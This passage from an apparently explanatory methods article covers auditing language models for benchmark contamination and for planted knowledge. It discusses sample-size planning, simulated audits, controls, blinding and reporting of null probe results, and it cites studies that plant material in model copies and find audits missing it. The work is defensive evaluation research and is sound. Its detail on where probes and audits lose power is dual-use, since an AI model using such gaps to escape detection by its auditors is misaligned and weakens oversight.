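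Shihab and colleagues first tested whether efficacy predicts power in six combinations of model and text source. They measured efficacy on one set of items, used it to predict the power of audits on other items, and compared the predictions with how often those audits detected the planted share. The predictions explained 83% to 98% of the variation in power. They were less accurate at intermediate levels of power, where they were off by an average of 6 to 25 percentage points.

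The seen and clean items in these six tests came from different sources, and a classifier that read only the text could tell them apart with an AUC of about 0.95. The results therefore show that efficacy predicts how well an audit detects whatever difference its score picks up, which may have been mostly a difference in subject or style.

### Why the budgets were too small

To get better controls, Shihab and colleagues split texts from a single source at random and trained models further on one half. They did this for 12 combinations of model and source, nine of which passed their validity checks. For a contaminated share of 20%, the formula gave sample sizes of 14 to 72 items. These should have provided 80% power every time, but the actual power ranged from 1% to 74%. In a typical case, the formula gave 59% of the items the audit needed.

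Poor measurement of efficacy was not the main reason for the formula's errors. In an earlier round, the formula still gave wrong answers when Shihab and colleagues used the efficacy of the audited items themselves. In one case, it predicted 77% power, but the audit achieved 56%.

A more likely reason is that the formula relies on a normal approximation, which can be poor for small samples. If 20% of the items in a 14-item audit are contaminated, only about three are seen items. The formula also uses the spread of clean items' scores, but scores from a mixture of clean and seen items are more spread out. If both groups have the same spread, the variance of the mixture is 1 + α(1 − α)e² times that of the clean items. With e = 3, a typical value in these tests, the variance is 2.4 times as large, which alone would raise the required number of items by about 40%.

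Shihab and colleagues also suspect that their significance test was too cautious. In the earlier round, its false-alarm rate was at most 1.3%, when up to 5% would have been acceptable. Excess caution probably explains little in the nine later tests, where the rate was between 3% and 6%. They did not test the possible causes separately.

The formula may work better when it gives larger sample sizes. For e = 0.5 and α = 10%, the extra variance is only 2%. In three other tests the formula gave sample sizes of 208 to 371 items, and the results were consistent with those numbers. But each sample size in those audits was double the previous one, so the audits could not have revealed a moderate error.

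### Simulating the audit

The solution is to run the planned audit many times on the calibration data and count how often it succeeds. Shihab and colleagues split the calibration items in half. On the first half, they simulated audits of increasing size, using the same significance test as the real audit, and looked for the smallest size that reached 80% power with some margin for error. They then tested this size on the second half, along with sizes 1.5 and 2 times as large, and chose the smallest that passed. If no size met the target on the first half, the procedure returned no recommendation.

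The planner gave a sample size in eight of the nine valid tests, and the resulting audits had 79% to 92% power, though the planner typically prescribed 36% more items than necessary. It gave no sample size in the ninth test. The formula had prescribed 22 items for that test, which gave 1% power because the score that looked best on the calibration items did not work on the others. An earlier version of the planner also gave no sample size in a case where 190 items would have given 99% power, so a missing answer doesn't mean that no audit could succeed.

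The chemistry auditors could simulate their own audit in the same way. They would save the activations of each planted copy on a large set of notes, draw 400 notes at random, and run the whole procedure on them, including the search over layers and the threshold from shuffled labels. Repeating this with different numbers of notes would show how many they need. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* recommends saving the result for every item by default so that researchers can calculate power without rerunning the model.

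None of this helps if the controls are bad. Shihab and colleagues require four checks:

- A classifier that reads only the text must not be able to separate seen from clean items. In the nine valid tests, the upper 95% limit of its AUC was at most 0.55.
- Clean items must get similar scores whether or not the model was trained on other benchmark items.
- The scores of clean and seen items must not change with the contaminated share.
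- Near-copies and repeated answers to the same item must count as one item.

The first check is useful for the chemistry notes too. If a simple classifier can tell hopeful notes from doubtful ones by their vocabulary, a successful probe may be detecting only the vocabulary, and the sensitivity measured on planted copies would be too high.

### The price of allowing for mismatch

*CleanScore* shows how an allowance for imperfect controls can remove most of an audit's power. It compares a model's accuracy on each public question with its accuracy on two new rewrites that keep the same numbers and answer. A model that memorised the public wording should do better on it. Because the rewrites may also be harder, the audit measures the gap that rewriting alone causes, using control questions that were never public. It then allows this gap to differ between the control questions and the benchmark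 by up to 2 percentage points.

Under the full rule, a gap counts as an advantage only if its interval excludes zero both before and after these corrections. In simulations, the rule detected planted advantages at the following rates (ARC is a set of multiple-choice science questions).

| Benchmark | Audited questions | Control questions | 5-point advantage | 10 points | 15 points | 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
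| GSM8K | 200 | 60 | 0% | 5% | 23% | 58% |
| GSM8K | 200 | 200 | 1% | 13% | 54% | 91% |
| GSM8K | 800 | 200 | 6% | 58% | 98% | 100% |
| ARC | 200 | 40 | 2% | 11% | 34% | 64% |
| ARC | 200 | 200 | 3% | 36% | 86% | 100% |
| ARC | 800 | 200 | 21% | 87% | 100% | 100% |

Before the corrections, the interval on 200 questions usually extended 3 to 6 points either side of the estimate. Afterwards, it extended about 17 points on average. Most of this increase comes from measuring the ordinary gap on only 40 or 60 control questions, and little comes from the 2-point allowance. The researchers have registered a larger audit with 800 questions and 900 controls. In simulations, it detects a 10-point advantage at least 95% of the time for each of five models. With 300 controls, it would almost never detect that advantage in three of them.

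A wider allowance for mismatch protects against error but makes the audit less precise. In one simulation with a true mismatch of 5 points, intervals with no allowance contained the right answer only 44.5% of the time. Intervals with a 5-point allowance nearly always contained it but were about twice as wide.

*Excess Separability* had a similar problem. The standard deviation of the surface baseline it subtracts was 1.3 to 1.56 times that of the test's chance variation. If the two sources of error are independent, the total standard deviation is 1.6 to 1.9 times the one used in the test. Correcting for this raised the p-value of the paper's only significant result from 0.0075 to 0.0745.

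The chemistry auditors can reduce the uncertainty in their measured miss rate by making more copies, just as adding control questions would help *CleanScore*. But more copies would not help with the invisible share q, which is more like the 2-point allowance.

### Can the audit find a real plant?

Power simulations usually assume that the knowledge would appear in the quantity the audit measures. *CleanScore* tested this by training four small models on the public wording of 100 questions, four times each. Relative to questions the models hadn't trained on, accuracy rose by 25 points on the wording they saw and by 19 points on rewrites they had never seen. The audit measures only the 6-point difference between these gains, so even a precise null would not rule out a lot of contamination.

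The same experiment on ARC failed at first. The model's loss on its training data fell from 1.01 to 0.16, as if it had learned the questions, but its accuracy on them fell by 18 points. The researchers had required in advance that accuracy on the leaked questions rise by at least 5 points relative to others, so they discarded the plant. They had trained the model to answer with a letter, but the audit scored the probability it assigned to the text of each option. When they planted the text of the correct option instead, accuracy rose by 49 points on the leaked wording and 51 on the rewrites. The rewrites left the options unchanged, so the audit would have reported a gap of −2 points between the two wordings.

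Auditors should therefore run their entire procedure on at least one strong plant before they probe the target. *SteerCheck* (2026), which audits attempts to change a model's behaviour by altering its activations, states that "a negative audit is uninterpretable until the gate is shown to be passable". Its researchers chose their positive controls before they had access to the final test data. *Excess Separability* found nothing in models that other researchers had deliberately contaminated, at either of the two levels it tried. Its null results on other models are therefore weak evidence that those models are clean.

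### Dividing a fixed number of training runs

Suppose the chemistry auditors can train up to 120 planted copies. They could use a few recipes with many copies of each, use more recipes with fewer copies of each, or spread the copies over several doses.

The best choice depends on how much sensitivity varies between recipes. Let μ be the average sensitivity across recipes at some dose and τ its standard deviation between recipes. If the auditors use R recipes equally often and train N copies in all at that dose, the standard error of their estimate of μ is

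√( τ²/R + (μ(1 − μ) − τ²)/N )

The first term comes from the choice of recipes, and only adding more recipes can reduce it. The second comes from chance variation among individual copies. The hierarchical model treats incidental knowledge as one more recipe, so the relevant sensitivity is μ.

Suppose μ is 95% at 1,000 documents and τ is 10 percentage points, which would happen if the probe works almost perfectly for most recipes and much less well for a few. The standard errors are then:

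| Recipes | Doses | Copies per recipe at each dose | Standard error at 1,000 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 60 | 7.3 points |
| 4 | 1 | 30 | 5.3 points |
| 12 | 1 | 10 | 3.4 points |
| 2 | 5 | 12 | 8.1 points |
| 12 | 5 | 2 | 4.9 points |

With two recipes, doubling the number of copies to 240 would reduce the standard error only from 7.3 to 7.2 points. Twelve recipes at five doses give a more precise estimate at 1,000 documents than two recipes at that dose alone, even though only 24 of the 120 copies contain 1,000 documents. They also cover the rest of the dose-response curve. If recipes made no difference, the only drawback of using more would be the work of writing them.

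The contamination experiments suggest that repeating the same training is often the least valuable use of a run. In *CleanScore*'s mathematics experiment, the average effect on the leaked wording ranged from 12.5 to 46 points between models, but the four runs of each model differed by at most 9 points. Three extra runs per model did not narrow the interval for the share of the effect that carried over to rewrites, because every run used the same questions. Auditors still need some repetition, because if a probe finds nothing in a single run, they can't tell whether the probe fails on that training recipe or the run was unlucky. They also have to treat runs, rather than test items, as the independent units. The smallest effect that *A Controlled, Internally Audited Negative Result* (2026), a study of deepfake detectors, could detect was 0.9 AUC points if each video counted as independent,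 but 1.5 points when the three training runs per condition were the unit.

The auditors should use every recipe at every dose. If they planted ten documents with one recipe and 1,000 with another, they couldn't tell whether the dose or the recipe caused a difference in detection. They could start with two copies of each combination, then use a few reserved runs at doses where detection differs between recipes.

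### Copies with nothing planted

The auditors also need copies that receive the same further training without the planted material. They don't need many to calculate the likelihood ratio of a null result. If 20 such copies give no false alarms, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 14%, but with a 5% miss rate this would only raise the ratio from 0.05 to 0.058.

More importantly, they show whether the probe is reacting to the planted knowledge or to the training. Shihab and colleagues trained models on the answers to test questions without the questions. The audit's score seemed to separate the exposed items from others, with an efficacy of 0.19. But models that received the same training without any test material showed the same difference, and subtracting it left −0.01. *CleanScore* similarly repeated its fine-tuning on ARC without leaked questions and found apparent effects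 of at most 2 points, compared with 24 to 51 points with them.

For the chemistry model, some of the unplanted copies should also be trained on AI-written laboratory stories that contain no expectations. If the probe gives a positive result on those copies, it is probably responding to the style of the stories.

Reducing false alarms can make a probe less sensitive. In *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information*, Liang, Yue and colleagues (2026) studied probes that predict whether an image classifier is right. They tested whether signals from inside the classifier improve these predictions, using artificial labels for which the signals could add nothing beyond the classifier's stated confidence. A neural-network probe showed an improvement in 308 of 600 tests. The software kept the most accurate version of the probe, but the researchers were comparing the quality of its probabilities.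 Choosing the version with the best probabilities removed all the false detections.

Liang and colleagues planted a weak signal in 40 simulations, and the repaired comparison missed it in all of them. A different test found the signal in 21 of the 40 and gave one false alarm in 40 simulations without it. Auditors who change a probe to stop false alarms therefore have to measure its sensitivity again.

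### Tuning, freezing and blinding

If the auditors choose a probe because it worked well on certain copies, its detection rate on those copies will be too high. Suppose they test 30 probes on 20 copies, and each probe has a true sensitivity of 80%. If the probes' results were independent, there would be an 88% chance that at least one of them detected 19 or 20 of the copies. Real probes tested on the same copies would be correlated, so the bias would be smaller, but the auditors would still tend to pick a probe that had done well partly by chance.

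The chemistry auditors should therefore use one set of plants to choose the layers, classifier, notes and threshold, and another to measure sensitivity. Shihab and colleagues separate the data for fitting the score, planning the audit and running it, and keep all versions of a document in the same part. The chemistry auditors should also keep all copies made with the same recipe in the same set. Otherwise, the measured sensitivity would not show how the probe handles a recipe it wasn't tuned on.

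*Measurement Under Selection* (2026) also searches one part of its data for patterns in language models' mistakes and confirms them in another. The researchers shuffled the mistakes to measure false reports and planted patterns to measure power. The confirmation step reduced false reports, but a clean split of the data doesn't guarantee enough power, since the method detected planted patterns 80% of the time only when the patterns changed the error rate by about 36 to 47 points.

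After tuning, the auditors should freeze the procedure by recording it in full before they measure sensitivity or probe the original model. The procedure can include refitting the probe on each model's activations, so the probe's weights can differ between models, but the auditors must refit it the same way every time, with the same notes and the same search over layers. They should also fix the prior, the behavioural check for successful plants and the smallest amount of knowledge that counts.

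The people who run the probe should not know which model is the original. A colleague could give the original, the planted copies and the unplanted copies random labels, and reveal them only after the team has recorded all results. Otherwise someone might rerun a probe that gave an awkward result, or exclude a few strange notes from one model but not from another. Ideally, the team would also automate the scoring, since file dates or sizes could identify the original.

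If the auditors think of a better probe after a null result, they can use it, but they need to report it as an addition and calibrate the two probes together as one instrument.

### What a report of a null should state

Even a well-designed study can produce uninformative null results, and its report should identify them. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) calculated the smallest effect it could reliably detect for each of its null results. In its hardest setting, the agents' typical error was 0.69 and the study could detect a reduction of 0.36, so finding no improvement was informative. In an easier setting, the smallest detectable reduction was 0.38 but the typical error was only 0.28, so even perfect answers would not have produced a detectable improvement. The researchers drew no conclusion from that result.

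A report of a null probe result should state at least:

- the property that the auditors looked for, and the smallest amount of it that counts as present
- the procedure, when they froze it, and every later change
- the probe's score on the original model and the upper limit for that score
- the number of recipes, doses and independent copies, with the detections for each combination
- how many plants failed the behavioural check, and the detection rate with and without them
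- the false alarms on unplanted copies, and any validity check that failed
- the detection limit, with the upper end of its interval
- the likelihood ratio of the null result for each amount, and the highest prior at which the conclusion holds
- the assumed invisible share q, the reasons for it, and how the conclusion changes if it is larger

A report on the chemistry model could state its main results in one paragraph. The probe detected nothing, with an AUC of 0.52 on 400 notes and an upper limit of 0.57. In tests on 12 recipes that the auditors had not used for tuning, it detected 1 of 24 copies with ten planted documents, 12 of 24 with 100 and 23 of 24 with 1,000. If planted and incidental knowledge are equally easy to detect, a curve fitted to all five doses implies that the null result divides the odds that the model has 1,000 documents' worth of knowledge by about 20, halves the odds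 for 100 documents' worth and barely changes the odds for ten. If a fifth of incidental knowledge is undetectable by the probe, the factor of 20 falls to about 4.
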